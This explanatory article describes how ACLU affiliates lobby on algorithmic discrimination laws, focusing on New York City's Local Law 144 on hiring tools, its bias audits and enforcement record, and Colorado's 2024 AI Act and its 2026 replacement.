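# The ACLU's state legislative advocacy on algorithmic discrimination laws

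## The ACLU's affiliates and how algorithmic discrimination laws work

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) is a United States membership organization, founded in 1920, that defends civil rights and civil liberties through lawsuits, lobbying and public education. Since at least 2018, its state affiliates have pressed legislatures and city councils to regulate automated decision systems (ADS), which are software whose scores, rankings or recommendations make or help make decisions about people. An employer may use an ADS to rank job applicants, a landlord to screen tenants, and a bank to price a loan. The affiliates' main concern is algorithmic discrimination, which is unlawful differential treatment of, or impact on, a protected group that results from using an ADS. A protected group shares a characteristic, such as race, sex or disability, on which the law forbids discrimination.

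### A national office and 54 affiliates

The ACLU has 54 affiliates, including at least one in every state, three in California, and one in Washington, D.C. Each is a separate corporation with its own executive director, who answers to an elected board. The national office lobbies Congress and federal agencies and runs specialized legal projects that lend lawyers to the affiliates. Most of the ACLU's work happens below the national level. *American Federalism and the American Civil Liberties Union*, by Dorsen and Herman, two presidents of the organization, attributes this to people dealing more often with local officials than with federal ones. Members belong to both the national organization and their affiliate, and the two share income under a formula that sustains small affiliates in states with few donors. A national department also helps affiliates plan their advocacy in state capitals.

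Affiliates do not have to agree with the national office or with one another. The ACLU's constitution calls for "general unity rather than absolute uniformity". Dorsen and Herman give the example of a case about Nike's advertising that the Supreme Court took up in 2003. The Northern California affiliate joined the national office in a brief supporting Nike, while the Southern California affiliate thought the company was wrong and stayed out. Affiliates have the same freedom on bills about automated decisions, so the New York affiliate's position on a bill is weak evidence of what the Colorado affiliate will accept.

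The ACLU's national office has worked partly to defend state laws against preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In 2026 it criticized a draft bill by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan that would largely prohibit states from regulating AI developers and block them from enforcing protections they already have. If Congress adopted the bill, much of what ACLU affiliates had won in their states could lapse.

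### What an affiliate does on a bill

Public testimony is a small part of lobbying. The ACLU of Colorado's *Legislative Recap* (2026) reports that the affiliate worked on 79 bills during the state's 2026 session. Three staff members testified 36 times on 25 of those bills. The team also held 420 one-to-one meetings with legislators and attended 108 coalition and task force meetings. Of the bills the affiliate supported, 28 passed and 15 failed. Of those it opposed, 5 passed and 14 failed. These totals include bills on jails, surveillance, sex work and many other subjects besides AI, and a bill's passage does not prove that the affiliate's support caused it.

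In November 2020, Schwarz (2020) testified for the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU), the ACLU's New York affiliate, before a New York City Council committee on the bill that became Local Law 144, the city's law on hiring software. His testimony, *Oversight and Regulation of Automated Decision Systems*, praised the bill's aim, opposed it "in its current form", and listed the changes the NYCLU wanted. Lobbyists in some states call this position "oppose unless amended". The sponsor learns which changes would win the group's support, and anyone can later judge the final law against the public record.

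The hearing came late in a longer campaign. In January 2018, August 2018 and March 2019, the NYCLU and partner organizations had sent open letters about the city's task force on automated decisions. A long "shadow report" followed in December 2019. Coalition letters show legislators that many groups want the same thing, though the signatories have to settle on demands they can all accept.

Affiliates also seek a place in the bodies that draft or revise a law. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1468* (2024) created a 26-member task force on artificial intelligence and reserved one seat for "a statewide civil liberties organization". Other seats went to labor, disability advocates, developers, small businesses and the industry's trade associations. The member list in the Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force's *Report and Recommendations* (2025) includes Anaya Robinson, the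 ACLU of Colorado's public policy director. On October 21, 2024, the task force heard presentations from the ACLU, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM. Much of the argument over these laws is about the wording of individual clauses, and the ACLU of Colorado's *Algorithmic Discrimination* (2024), a set of slides from that week, quotes the clauses of the state's AI law that the affiliate disliked.

### How a neutral tool can discriminate

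In March 2025 the national ACLU and the ACLU of Colorado, with the legal group Public Justice (2025) and a private law firm, filed a complaint with state and federal civil rights agencies on behalf of a woman they identify as D.K. She is Indigenous and Deaf, and speaks with a deaf accent. According to the ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025), she had worked for several years at Intuit, a financial software company, and had earned good reviews and annual bonuses. When she applied for promotion to a seasonal manager job, Intuit had her take an automated video interview from the vendor HireVue, and she was not promoted. HR Dive reported that she had asked for human-generated captions. Her lawyers allege that the tool did not subtitle all of the spoken questions and instructions. They also allege that it could not accurately turn her speech into text, according to Bloomberg Government's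 *Intuit, HireVue Accused of AI Job Bias Against Deaf Woman* (2025).

These are allegations, but they show how harm can occur without a prejudiced person being involved. Speech recognition software makes more mistakes with some accents than with others. An assessment that relies on the faulty transcript gives the speaker a lower score, and the manager who reads the score has no reason to suspect the transcript. Training data can produce a similar result. Schwarz used a legal scholar's phrase, "bias in, bias out", to describe how a system that learns from past decisions will repeat whatever bias those decisions contained.

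Discrimination law has two main theories. Disparate treatment requires proof that someone treated a person worse because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact does not require proof of intent, so a neutral practice can be unlawful because it disproportionately harms a protected group. The Supreme Court first recognized disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971, and Congress wrote it into federal employment law in 1991, as Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability* explains.

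In an employment case, the worker first shows that a practice screens out one group at a higher rate. The employer can then respond that the practice is related to the job and necessary to the business. The worker can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to adopt. For the first step, federal agencies have long used a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. If a test passes 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the women's rate is 60% of the men's. A ratio below 80% is a warning sign but does not settle liability by itself.

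Software has no intent to prove, so disparate impact is often the only realistic legal claim for someone an algorithm has rejected. SHRM's *New Executive Order Seeks to Limit Disparate-Impact Liability* reports that an order President Trump signed on April 23, 2025 told federal agencies to deprioritize enforcement that rests solely on this theory. State law matters more when federal agencies pull back. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, and workers can still sue, but a management-side lawyer told Axios (*The latest blow to civil rights in the workplace*, 2025) that his firm was considering using the order to get pending cases dismissed.

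The ACLU agrees that existing laws against discrimination offer some protection, but its *Your Questions Answered* explains that companies often use AI in these decisions without disclosing it. A rejected applicant who does not know that software scored her cannot compare her score with anyone else's, and is unlikely to find a lawyer. Most of the new bills therefore add testing, disclosure and record-keeping duties that apply before any lawsuit.

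### The parts of a typical law

*U.S. State AI Legislation* (Rice, Francis and Lamont, 2024), a survey for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, found a common framework in the main state bills of 2023 and 2024.

Algorithmic discrimination laws apply to consequential decisions, meaning decisions on access to employment, housing, credit, insurance, health care, education or a similar essential good. Legislators also have to decide how large a part software must play in a decision for the law to apply, which Rice and colleagues call the most debated question. For example, a recruiter might let software rank 500 applicants and read only the top 20. If the law covers any tool that "facilitates" a decision, it plainly covers this one. If the tool must be the "controlling factor", the employer can reply that a human made the choice. Industry representatives object that "facilitates" could cover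 calculators and spreadsheets, while civil rights groups object that "controlling factor" lets a company avoid the law by having an employee rubber-stamp the result. The intermediate wording, "substantial factor", satisfied neither side. Exemptions reduce coverage further, often for small businesses, anti-fraud tools, or companies that another statute already regulates.

**Testing.** An impact assessment is a documented review of a system's purpose, data, performance and discrimination risks. An audit is narrower and measures the system's results against particular metrics. Local Law 144 requires a bias audit, in which an independent auditor calculates how a hiring tool's results differ by sex and by race or ethnicity. Rice and colleagues caution that an audit alone is usually not enough to judge a system's risk, and that auditors lack agreed standards.

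**Notice, explanation and appeal.** Notice requirements make a company tell people, before a decision, that it is using an automated system and for what. If the company refuses someone, explanation requirements typically make it give the main reasons, how much the system contributed, and the type and source of the data. Some bills also let people correct wrong data. Most include either a right to appeal to a human reviewer afterwards or a right to opt out of the automated process beforehand. An opt-out would have mattered more to D.K. than an appeal, since her complaint concerns the interview itself.

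**Duties of developers and deployers.** The developer is the company that builds an automated decision system (ADS), and the deployer is the employer, landlord, lender or other body that uses it on people. Legislators divide the duties between them because the developer knows how it trained the model and the deployer sees what happens to real applicants. Developers usually have to test their product and hand over documentation, while deployers have to notify people, monitor results and run a risk management program.

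Some bills prohibit algorithmic discrimination outright. Others, including the Colorado AI Act of 2024, impose a duty of care, which requires companies to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination. Whether a company has violated a prohibition depends on the outcome, as in the first step of disparate impact law. Under a duty of care, a company is judged on its efforts, so it may escape liability if it was careful, even when its tool does harm. Industry groups have tended to support the duty of care for that reason, while consumer advocates worry that it departs from civil rights standards.

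**Defenses.** If a state attorney general sues a bank over a discriminatory credit model, a rebuttable presumption means the bank is treated as having met its duty once it shows that it took certain steps, such as completing paperwork, unless the attorney general proves otherwise. With an affirmative defense, the bank escapes liability for a violation only if it proves the facts the law specifies, for instance that it found and fixed the problem through its own testing. A right to cure gives the bank time to fix the violation before the attorney general can bring a case. One version of AB 2930, a 2024 California bill, allowed 45 days.

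Most of the bills that Rice and colleagues reviewed let only the state attorney general enforce them. The alternative is a private right of action, which lets people harmed by a violation sue under the statute themselves. Civil rights groups want this right, while industry groups fear a flood of lawsuits. Many bills also preserve people's claims under existing civil rights law.

In its *Testimony on Consumer Protection and Safety Relating to the Use of AI*, the NYCLU called for several of these provisions: broad coverage, impartial impact assessments, clear notice, a chance to contest the result, and a way to request disability accommodations. The affiliate also gave legislators existing texts to work from, including a state bill called the Digital Fairness Act. Lobbyists have long offered legislators ready-made language, and companies do it too.

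### How bills borrow from one another

For *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the ACLU and Brown University's Center for Tech Responsibility collected 1,804 bills on AI and automated decisions introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025. Of these, 1,564 came from the states and Washington, D.C., and 240 from Congress. When the researchers first sorted the bills by theme, 319 fell into the group on regulating high-risk systems through audits, impact assessments and notice, compared with 542 on deepfakes and other generated content and 531 on task forces.

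The researchers then compared every bill with three model bills, which are templates for legislators to adapt. One reportedly came from Workday, a large human resources software company. The other two came from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC). A program split each text into sentences, ignored those under ten words, and scored how closely each remaining sentence of the model bill matched the bill, allowing for small insertions and deletions. The researchers counted a bill as highly similar if at least ten sentences scored 80% or more.

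| Model bill | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to mid-April) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

At most 25 of the 1,804 bills therefore drew heavily on any of the three. Five of the 12 matches with the Lawyers' Committee text were bills in Congress, including the AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, which the ACLU endorsed. All nine Workday matches were state bills, including two in California and one in Rhode Island. Pham and colleagues suggest that press coverage and organized opposition may partly explain the drop in Workday matches in 2025. That is possible, but the evidence is weak because the drop was only from five bills to one and the data covered only part of 2025.

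The method also handles only English, so it leaves out more than 20 Puerto Rican bills. The researchers trimmed the 245 longest bills to the passages around their keywords, keeping 23% of the words on average, which may have removed borrowed sentences. Similarity between texts doesn't show who copied whom. Three bills from 2023 resemble the Workday text, which became public only in March 2024. The company may have shared its draft privately before then, or built it from those bills.

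A test that requires ten matching sentences will also miss a borrowed two-word phrase, which can be the borrowing that matters most to a lobbyist. Rice and colleagues trace the phrase "substantial factor" to Connecticut's SB 2 in early 2024. Colorado's legislators adopted the term in a law that same year, although SB 2 had not passed. SB 2 itself fell below the threshold for similarity to Workday's model legislation, even though an earlier investigation by the news site The Record had linked the two. Legislators in other states also drew on early versions of California's AB 2930 and its 2023 predecessor.

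An affiliate has reason to follow drafting fights in other states because a definition that another affiliate fails to change can easily become the opening draft in its own legislature. The sponsor can then present the wording as a compromise that another state has already tested, and the affiliate has to argue for reopening it. Favorable wording spreads the same way. Enacted texts probably carry the most weight because there are so few of them. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025), legislators enacted only about 9% of the bills it tracked, and most of those dealt with government use of AI or state investment.

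## Coverage and bias audits: New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 regulates the software that employers use to hire and promote people. The City Council passed it on November 10, 2021, and it became law without the mayor's signature. It officially took effect on January 1, 2023. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, wrote two drafts of the detailed rules before adopting a final version, which took effect on July 5, 2023.

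### What employers must do

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers automated employment decision tools, which it defines as software that is derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or artificial intelligence and issues a score, classification or recommendation. The software is covered only if the employer uses that output to "substantially assist or replace" its own judgment when screening candidates for a job or promotion. Spreadsheets, calculators and junk email filters are excluded.

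DCWP had to define "substantially assist" because the phrase is vague. Under its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors. The law does not cover an employer that gives a software score and an interview equal weight.

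An employer may not use a covered tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must first post on its website a summary of the results and the date it starts using the tool. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. Candidates can find out what data the tool collects and where the data comes from on the website or by asking in writing.

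A first violation costs up to $500, and later ones cost $500 to $1,500 each. Every day of unlawful use is a separate violation, so an employer that used an unaudited tool for 30 days could owe up to $44,000, plus penalties for any missing notices.

The law does not expressly let candidates sue over a missing audit or notice. It provides only that it does not limit any right they have to sue, or the power of the city's Commission on Human Rights to enforce the city's discrimination law.

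### The arithmetic of a bias audit

For a tool that selects people, the auditor first works out each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants who advance. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the rate of the most selected group, which gives the impact ratio. Suppose that 400 men and 300 women apply, and that 100 men and 54 women advance:

- Men's selection rate: 100 ÷ 400 = 25%
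- Women's selection rate: 54 ÷ 300 = 18%
- Women's impact ratio: 18% ÷ 25% = 0.72

A ratio of 0.72 is below the 0.8 warning line of the four-fifths rule. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that Local Law 144 sets no threshold and requires no action after a bad result. An employer that publishes the 0.72 can keep using the tool, but using even a fair tool without an audit breaks the law. The figure could still matter in a discrimination case under another statute.

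Many tools score everyone instead of selecting a few. For these, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants and calculates what share of each group scored above it. The rules also require auditors to compare combinations of sex and race, which can show gaps that do not appear in the figures for sex alone. In DCWP's worked example, a tool scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". Women's impact ratio of 0.82 looks acceptable, but only 25% of Asian women scored above the median, against 75% of Hispanic men, which gives a ratio of 0.33. The combined figures rest on small numbers, since the example has only 12 Asian women.

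### From the bill to the law

The bill the NYCLU opposed in November 2020 regulated only the sale of hiring tools. As Schwarz told the council, an employer could have kept using a tool it already had, or built its own, without any audit. The council, which also heard from other groups, fixed this before passing the law. It did less to meet the NYCLU's requests on enforcement.

| What the NYCLU asked for in 2020 | What the council enacted |
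|---|---|
| Reach tools already in use and tools built in-house | Yes: the law applies to use |
| Cover rejecting and rating candidates, as well as picking preferred ones | Largely: the law covers scores, classifications and recommendations used in screening |
| An independent audit process that experts and stakeholders design, with public results | Partly: an independent auditor and a published summary |
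| Notice that helps candidates recognize discrimination | Partly: advance notice of the traits assessed, but not of how the tool treats different groups |
| A private right of action | No new right; existing rights to sue remain |
| Attorneys' fees for candidates who win | No |
| Protection from retaliation | No |

### Which tools count

DCWP's rulemaking reopened the question of which tools the law covers. Schwarz commented on the first draft in *Testimony of Daniel Schwarz* (2022) and on the second in *Testimony of Daniel Schwarz* (2023). The later comments repeat most of the earlier ones because, he wrote, the new draft had not fixed the problems. He objected most to the test that a tool's output must outweigh every other criterion. If an employer used two tools and weighted them equally, neither would outweigh the other, so neither would need an audit, even though software had made the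 whole decision.

Business groups wanted narrow coverage. In DCWP's *Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* (2023), the payroll and human resources company ADP praised the test for leaving out "supplemental uses" of machine learning. The US Chamber of Commerce went further, asking DCWP to cover only tools that employers rely on exclusively and to exempt automated résumé searches. The Chamber argued that software lets employers consider more applicants and avoid their own unconscious bias, and that the rules would make hiring harder during a labor shortage.

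Some companies agreed with the NYCLU. BABL AI, which sells algorithm audits, told DCWP that employers rarely use tools in the ways the definition describes. Recruiters usually see a score beside a profile and other information, so an employer can plausibly say the score was just one factor. BABL AI stood to gain from a broader audit requirement, but others made the same point. At the hearing, the founder of Pymetrics, a hiring software company, warned that the draft would exempt many or most hiring technologies (DCWP, 2023). Selvena Brooks-Powers, a council member who had voted for the law, called the definition a possible loophole because people always play some role in hiring.

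DCWP kept the test and narrowed the definition. Its first draft had covered tools that "overrule or modify" other conclusions, but the final rule covers only those that overrule them.

The agency did close one loophole. The second draft covered machine learning only if it involved cross-validation, a way of checking a model against data held back from training. HireVue, the video interview company in D.K.'s complaint, pointed out that this step is optional, so a vendor could escape the law by skipping it. The final rule does not mention cross-validation.

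The final rule also keeps an exemption for transcription and translation software. Schwarz had objected that transcription tools have known racial biases and that their output can feed into other tools. D.K.'s complaint alleges a similar problem. A tool that scores the transcript may still need an audit, but the required calculations would not show whether faulty transcription caused a low score.

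### What an audit leaves out

Schwarz objected that the drafts covered only sex and race or ethnicity, and not age, disability or other grounds of discrimination. The law would have allowed DCWP to require more, because it describes the disparate impact test as one part of an audit. The final rule sets its required calculations as a minimum, but Gerchick and colleagues found that nearly every audit reported only the required groups.

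There is a practical difficulty with adding groups. The Future of Privacy Forum told DCWP that disability, sexual orientation and religion are hard to estimate from limited data, and that people may not want to disclose them. This is a good reason for caution about calculating more ratios. It is a weaker objection to the NYCLU's other requests, which were for a broader review of how the tool works. Schwarz wanted auditors to examine:

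- where the training data came from and whether it represents the likely applicants
- whether the tool relies on a proxy, meaning a seemingly neutral fact that stands in for race or another protected trait
- what less discriminatory inputs the developer considered
- whether the traits that the tool measures are necessary for the job

An auditor does not need to know how many Deaf people applied to check whether a video interview measures anything the job requires. DCWP did not require any of these checks.

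The NYCLU had more success on smaller points. Schwarz had asked for an explanation of the data behind the published figures, and the final rule requires one. He had also warned that very small groups could produce misleading statistics. Auditors may now leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, though they must justify the exclusion and still publish the group's numbers.

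DCWP also strengthened the independence of auditors, which the NYCLU had called for in 2020. The first draft let a company's own staff conduct the audit if they had not helped develop or use the tool. The second draft ruled out anyone who works for, or has a financial interest in, the employer or the vendor. ADP wanted the earlier version back, arguing that insiders often know the systems best. The Chamber added that outside auditors have no universal standards or certification. DCWP kept the stricter rule, although companies still choose their auditors.

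Employers won a concession that lets several of them rely on one audit of the same tool, as long as each contributes its own data or has never used the tool. ADP argued that separate audits would burden small and medium-sized businesses. But combined data can hide what happens at any one company. Schwarz had warned that a tool may show no disparity at one cutoff score and a clear disparity at another. He wanted DCWP to bar employers from using a tool in a way materially different from how the auditor tested it, but the final rule contains no such ban.

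### Notice without an alternative

The law requires the notice to let a candidate request "an alternative selection process or accommodation". DCWP's draft rules added a sentence saying that employers do not have to provide an alternative process. Schwarz called the result "an empty protection" because employers could ignore the request. The final rule keeps that sentence. Candidates with disabilities may still be entitled to an accommodation under other laws.

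Employers objected to the ten-day wait. HireVue said that companies now fill many jobs within days or hours, so city residents would lose out to applicants from elsewhere. In comments included in DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023), the hospital system NYU Langone said that the delay would prolong staff shortages. It had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions in one year.

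The rules largely resolve this concern by letting employers post the notice on the employment section of their websites. An employer can post it before advertising a job and then screen applicants immediately. But a candidate who applies through another site may never see the notice.

### The compliance record

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) looked for published audits and notices from 391 employers. It found 13 different audit reports and 13 notices, according to Gerchick and colleagues. These low numbers fit the NYCLU's warning about the definition, but they do not prove that employers broke the law. An employer without a posted audit may be violating the law, may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or may not use such a tool. Outsiders cannot tell which, and the study's title refers to this problem.

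Gerchick and colleagues, two of whom work for the ACLU, ran a wider search and found 44 reports, covering 116 audits, that companies had published between July 2023 and early November 2024. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8.

Even the better results are uncertain because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. In the example above, suppose another 100 people applied without stating their sex. If all of them were women, the women's selection rate would be 13.5% (54 ÷ 400) if none advanced and 38.5% (154 ÷ 400) if all did. With the men's rate held at 25%, the women's impact ratio could range from 0.54 to 1.54.

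When the researchers did this calculation for the real audits, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

In 2020 Schwarz predicted that the bill would "give cover to vendors" that sold discriminatory systems. Some companies have used weak audits in this way. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the researchers could not find the number of applicants in each group in the public version of the audit. Another audit used scores from a random number generator, so it did not measure how the tool treats real people.

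The city did little to check any of this. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), Mayuga, who then led DCWP, told the council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. She described an "education-first approach" and said the agency had not received a significant number of complaints.

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller, 75% of test calls to 311, the city's information line, never reached DCWP. This may partly explain the lack of complaints. DCWP had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32, found at least 17 potential violations, and called the enforcement system "ineffective".

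Schwarz argued in 2020 that without private lawsuits the law would go largely unenforced, because the Commission on Human Rights lacked capacity. The council assigned enforcement to a different agency, which had much the same problem. The Comptroller's findings do not show whether private lawsuits or a better-equipped agency would be the more effective remedy.

The city has begun trying the second option. DCWP agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including staff training, written procedures and demonstrations of hiring tools. It also has more money and staff, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) tells businesses to expect more aggressive enforcement. That forecast is about the agency in general and does not show that employers have begun paying penalties under Local Law 144. The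 council has also ordered a study of how these tools affect employees, through the City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026).

DCWP's page for the rule lists no amendment since July 2023. Better enforcement will not extend the law to tools that its definition excludes, so an inspector who finds two equally weighted tools and no audit will still have no violation to report.

### What the NYCLU wants from the state

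In September 2024, Daniel Schwarz told two committees of the New York State Assembly that Local Law 144 was "far too weak" (*Testimony of Daniel Schwarz*, 2024). He asked legislators to pass the Bossware and Oppressive Technology (BOT) Act, which he said drew on lessons from the city's law. The bill would require impartial impact assessments that cover every protected class, accessibility for people with disabilities and the tool's validity. Employers would have to publish the results in a public registry, offer alternative selection procedures and provide human review and appeals. Unlike the city's law, the bill would prohibit tools with a discriminatory impact, so a bad result could have consequences, and it includes protections against workplace surveillance.

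The Digital Fairness Act, which the NYCLU also supported, covers more than employment. It would treat using personal information to get around civil rights laws as unlawful discrimination. It would also bar government agencies from using an automated decision system until the system had passed a civil rights audit by a neutral third party. Schwarz also recommended bans or moratoria on systems with a high risk of discrimination, such as those that judge people by their facial movements or tone of voice.

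The ACLU researchers' 2025 study, which drew on comments from Schwarz and other NYCLU staff, added more specific proposals for future laws. Employers would have to register a compliant audit with the enforcing agency before using a tool, and the agency would keep every audit on one public website. An employer that skipped the audit would be missing from that site, which is much easier to check than hundreds of company websites.

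## Duties, defenses and delays: the Colorado AI Act and its replacement

New York City's law covers only hiring and promotion. In May 2024 Colorado enacted a much broader law, the Colorado AI Act (Senate Bill 24-205), which also covered decisions on housing, loans, education and health care. It was due to take effect on February 1, 2026, but never did. Legislators postponed it, a federal court suspended its enforcement, and in May 2026 the legislature replaced it with a narrower law, Senate Bill 26-189. The ACLU of Colorado thought the first law was too weak, opposed delaying it, and then supported its replacement.

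### The duty of reasonable care

The 2024 act required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from "known or reasonably foreseeable risks" of algorithmic discrimination, as the privacy law blog Byte Back (2026) notes. The duty applied to high-risk systems, meaning those that made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in making one. The act also required risk and impact assessments and notices to the attorney general, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Colorado Legislature Repeals and Replaces Colorado AI Act* (2026). The Colorado Sun (2025) put the maximum fine at $20,000 per violation.

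Suppose a landlord uses a screening program that rejects Black applicants at twice the rate of white applicants with similar rental histories. The unequal rates alone would not have proved a violation. The attorney general would also have had to show that the risk was foreseeable and that the landlord or the software company had not taken reasonable care to prevent it. If the company had tested the program sensibly and missed the problem, the state could have lost the case.

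A coalition of 13 organizations, including the ACLU of Colorado, objected to this standard in slides titled *Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205) Coalition Letter*. They argued that American law prohibits discrimination whether or not a company took care to avoid it, and that one biased system can harm thousands or millions of people. They wanted the act to ban the sale or use of discriminatory systems. Their first argument is slightly too simple, because disparate impact law allows a defense of business necessity, though that defense depends on whether the practice is justified, not on how careful the employer was.

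### The ACLU of Colorado's four objections

In its October 2024 slides, the ACLU of Colorado accepted that the act provided a framework for preventing discrimination, but listed four problems: the affirmative defense, the rebuttable presumption, loopholes in definitions, and lack of access to information. Any of these problems could have defeated the case against the landlord or the software company.

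The affirmative defense protected a company that discovered and corrected a violation through user feedback, an internal review or adversarial testing (deliberately trying to make a system fail). The company also had to follow a recognized risk management framework, such as the one from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). If the software company found the unequal rates in its own review and corrected the program, the attorney general's case would fail. The clause did not mention compensation for the applicants the landlord had already rejected. One argument for the defense is that companies may avoid looking for bias if what they find becomes evidence against them.

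The rebuttable presumption protected a developer that had completed the documentation and other steps the act required. To overcome it, the attorney general would need proof of carelessness, much of which would be in the developer's own files.

The ACLU of Colorado's *Colorado Tech and Privacy Legislation* (2025) called for repealing both provisions, arguing that they rewarded companies for doing "the bare minimum" and made it extremely hard for consumers to get redress. This is a fair criticism of enforcement under the act. But both provisions applied only to cases the attorney general brought, so a rejected tenant who sued under the state's older anti-discrimination law would not have faced either.

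The act's definitions could have ended a case even before a court considered reasonable care. They excluded systems intended to perform "a narrow procedural task", so the landlord could claim that the program merely sorted applications. The affiliate also quoted a clause about systems that keep learning after a company sells or deploys them. Changes from that learning did not count as a "substantial modification" if they were planned for in the first impact assessment and described in the technical documentation, so a program could drift toward discriminatory results without legally counting as modified.

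The act required the usual explanation after an adverse decision, but the coalition wanted people to learn which traits the system measured, how it measured them and why they were relevant. Without those details, an applicant who hears that she scored poorly on "reliability" cannot tell whether the program counted late rent payments or her postal code, and she would have little to show the attorney general. The coalition also wanted companies to tell people what they could do to get a different result, as Minnesota's privacy law requires.

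### The coalition's request for more enforcers

The same 13 groups signed a letter, posted on the Consumer Federation of America's website, asking legislators to keep the act's broad coverage, notices, impact assessments, explanations and appeals. They also asked legislators to let consumers and local district attorneys sue companies that broke the law. The act classed violations as unfair trade practices, but it took away consumers' usual right to sue over them and let only the attorney general enforce it.

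In the slides, the coalition proposed deleting the language that gave the attorney general exclusive authority. It also proposed limiting the cure defense to accidental violations that harmed fewer than 100 people and that a reasonably careful company would have missed.

The coalition also tried to stop legislators from narrowing the act. Industry groups wanted it to cover only software that was the "controlling factor" in a decision. The coalition cited New York City's hiring law as a warning that companies would use a narrow definition to exempt themselves. If a company decides its tool is exempt and doesn't disclose it, nobody outside the company knows there is a decision to challenge.

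The slides also included a bargaining threat. Many of the provisions that industry disliked were already compromises, and if legislators reopened them, the coalition would push for stronger ones. For example, the original bill let companies withhold anything they considered "confidential or proprietary". The final act protected only trade secrets, and companies had to tell consumers when they withheld information for that reason. The coalition said it would try to remove even that protection if legislators reopened the issue.

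### The business case and two years of delay

Business groups argued that the act was too broad and too costly. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, told the state's task force that it was difficult, if not impossible, to define AI without regulating all consumer software. Some companies and educational institutions warned that appeals would tie up most of their staff, according to The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* (2026). Critics also blamed the law for software company Palantir's decision to move its headquarters from Denver to Miami. The move is weak evidence of harm, since companies relocate for many reasons and the law had not taken effect.

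Colorado's attorney general, who is responsible for enforcing the act, shared some of these concerns. In *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*, Weiser (2025) said that deployers should perhaps disclose their use of AI but not have to carry out costly impact assessments. He thought assessments made more sense for developers, with an exemption for startups. He also warned that the duties on deployers would create "a massive enforcement challenge" for his department, and recommended a one-year delay.

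Senate Bill 25-318 was the first attempt to revise the act. Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, who had sponsored the original law, introduced it on April 28, 2025, about ten days before the session ended. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25-318* (2025) shows that the Colorado Technology Association and the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce opposed it at a hearing on May 5. The state AFL-CIO, a federation of unions, was neutral, and the record lists no witness from the ACLU. Rodriguez then moved to postpone his own bill indefinitely, and the committee agreed, 5 to 2.

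In August 2025 the ACLU of Colorado called for keeping the February 2026 effective date. But it agreed with industry that the act's vague definitions could leave developers uncertain about how to comply. It recommended clearer definitions and suggested adopting NIST's framework, or a more protective one, as a guide to compliance. This was consistent with its criticism of the affirmative defense, because a company can follow a framework without gaining immunity for doing so.

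Legislators rejected the affiliate's advice on the effective date. Governor Jared Polis added the AI law to a special session that month, and Rodriguez sponsored a new bill, SB25B-004. Negotiators seemed close to a deal on a Sunday night, but it collapsed by Monday morning. They disagreed about joint and several liability, under which a person who wins a case can collect the full amount from either the developer or the deployer. Legislators reduced the bill to a delay of the law until June 30, 2026, and passed it 48 to 14 in the House and 29 to 3 in the Senate. Representative Brianna Titone, who had cosponsored the bill, withdrew her name and accused large technology companies of refusing to accept any liability.

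Polis then convened a working group, which met in private from October 2025. It drew on AI developers, organizations that use AI, and labor and advocacy groups, according to The Denver Post's *For second time, Gov. Polis convenes group to rewrite Colorado’s AI regulations* (2025). The Gazette's *Gov. Polis convenes new working group to address Colorado’s lingering AI law* (2025) reported 19 voting members, none of them legislators or lobbyists. Only five had served on the first task force. The Gazette named only one of the five, Loren Furman of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, so the ACLU of Colorado's seat on the task force does not show that it had one on the working group.

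On March 17, 2026, the working group announced a unanimous framework. Its members "pleaded with the legislature not to change any key points", according to a news story republished by ArcaMax, and legislators largely agreed.

### What the replacement changed

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaced the duty of care and the impact assessments with disclosure duties and rules about who pays when software contributes to discrimination.

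| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Software covered | Makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in it | More than a minimal factor in a consequential decision, and affects the outcome |
| Duty to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care | None in the act; existing anti-discrimination laws still apply |
| Impact assessments | Required | Not required |
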